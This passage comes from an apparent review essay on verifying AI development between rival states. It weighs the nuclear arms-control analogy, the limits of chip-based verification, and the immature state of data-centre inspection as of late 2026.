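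History also suggests that the cycle is not inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, and under the INF Treaty each country's inspectors lived beside the other's factories. But by then the two countries were used to being vulnerable to each other. If one country expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it would have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley therefore limits his argument to countries that each want warning of the other's progress, and he concedes that verification cannot create that shared interest.

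Daley recommends that specialists from rival countries start testing verification methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Seismologists did this for two decades before the nuclear test ban treaty, but AI is changing too fast for AI specialists to take that long.

### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Much of this thinking borrows from nuclear arms control, and critics say that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and harder to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and concludes that the comparison is useful despite these differences. Researchers can draw on it for a vocabulary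 to describe rivalry between states, for evidence of which policies are likely to fail, and for examples of radical ideas that governments have seriously considered.

Her reply is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but not of copying nuclear institutions. She also chose works that use the comparison to make recommendations, so her sample leaves out many people who reject it. The comparison works best for chips, which are scarce, countable and hard to make, like enriched uranium. It fails for trained models, because a country that gives up its chips can keep a finished model on a disk and run it on someone else's chips, whereas giving up uranium takes away the ability to build a bomb quickly.

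Other sceptics doubt even the comparison with chips. Ansari cites Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governments would have to control computers everywhere to control it. His argument is too pessimistic about today's largest training runs, which still need thousands of specialised chips, but it may become true of smaller models as efficiency improves.

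Baker's 2023 study makes the most careful case for optimism. He argued that with enough preparation, governments could make the problems of verifying AI no harder than those nuclear inspectors had managed before. They would need affordable, secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need an early, incomplete inspection system, like those nuclear inspections grew from, with the legal powers to expand quickly when politicians wanted it to.

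By late 2026 researchers had better designs and some measurements, but the experiments on power use, which Baker helped to write up, showed how much work remained. No international body had the right to inspect a data centre. The auditors that American companies promised to appoint under the White House accord could become a first step towards such inspections, although the companies will choose them and no foreign government will see their reports.
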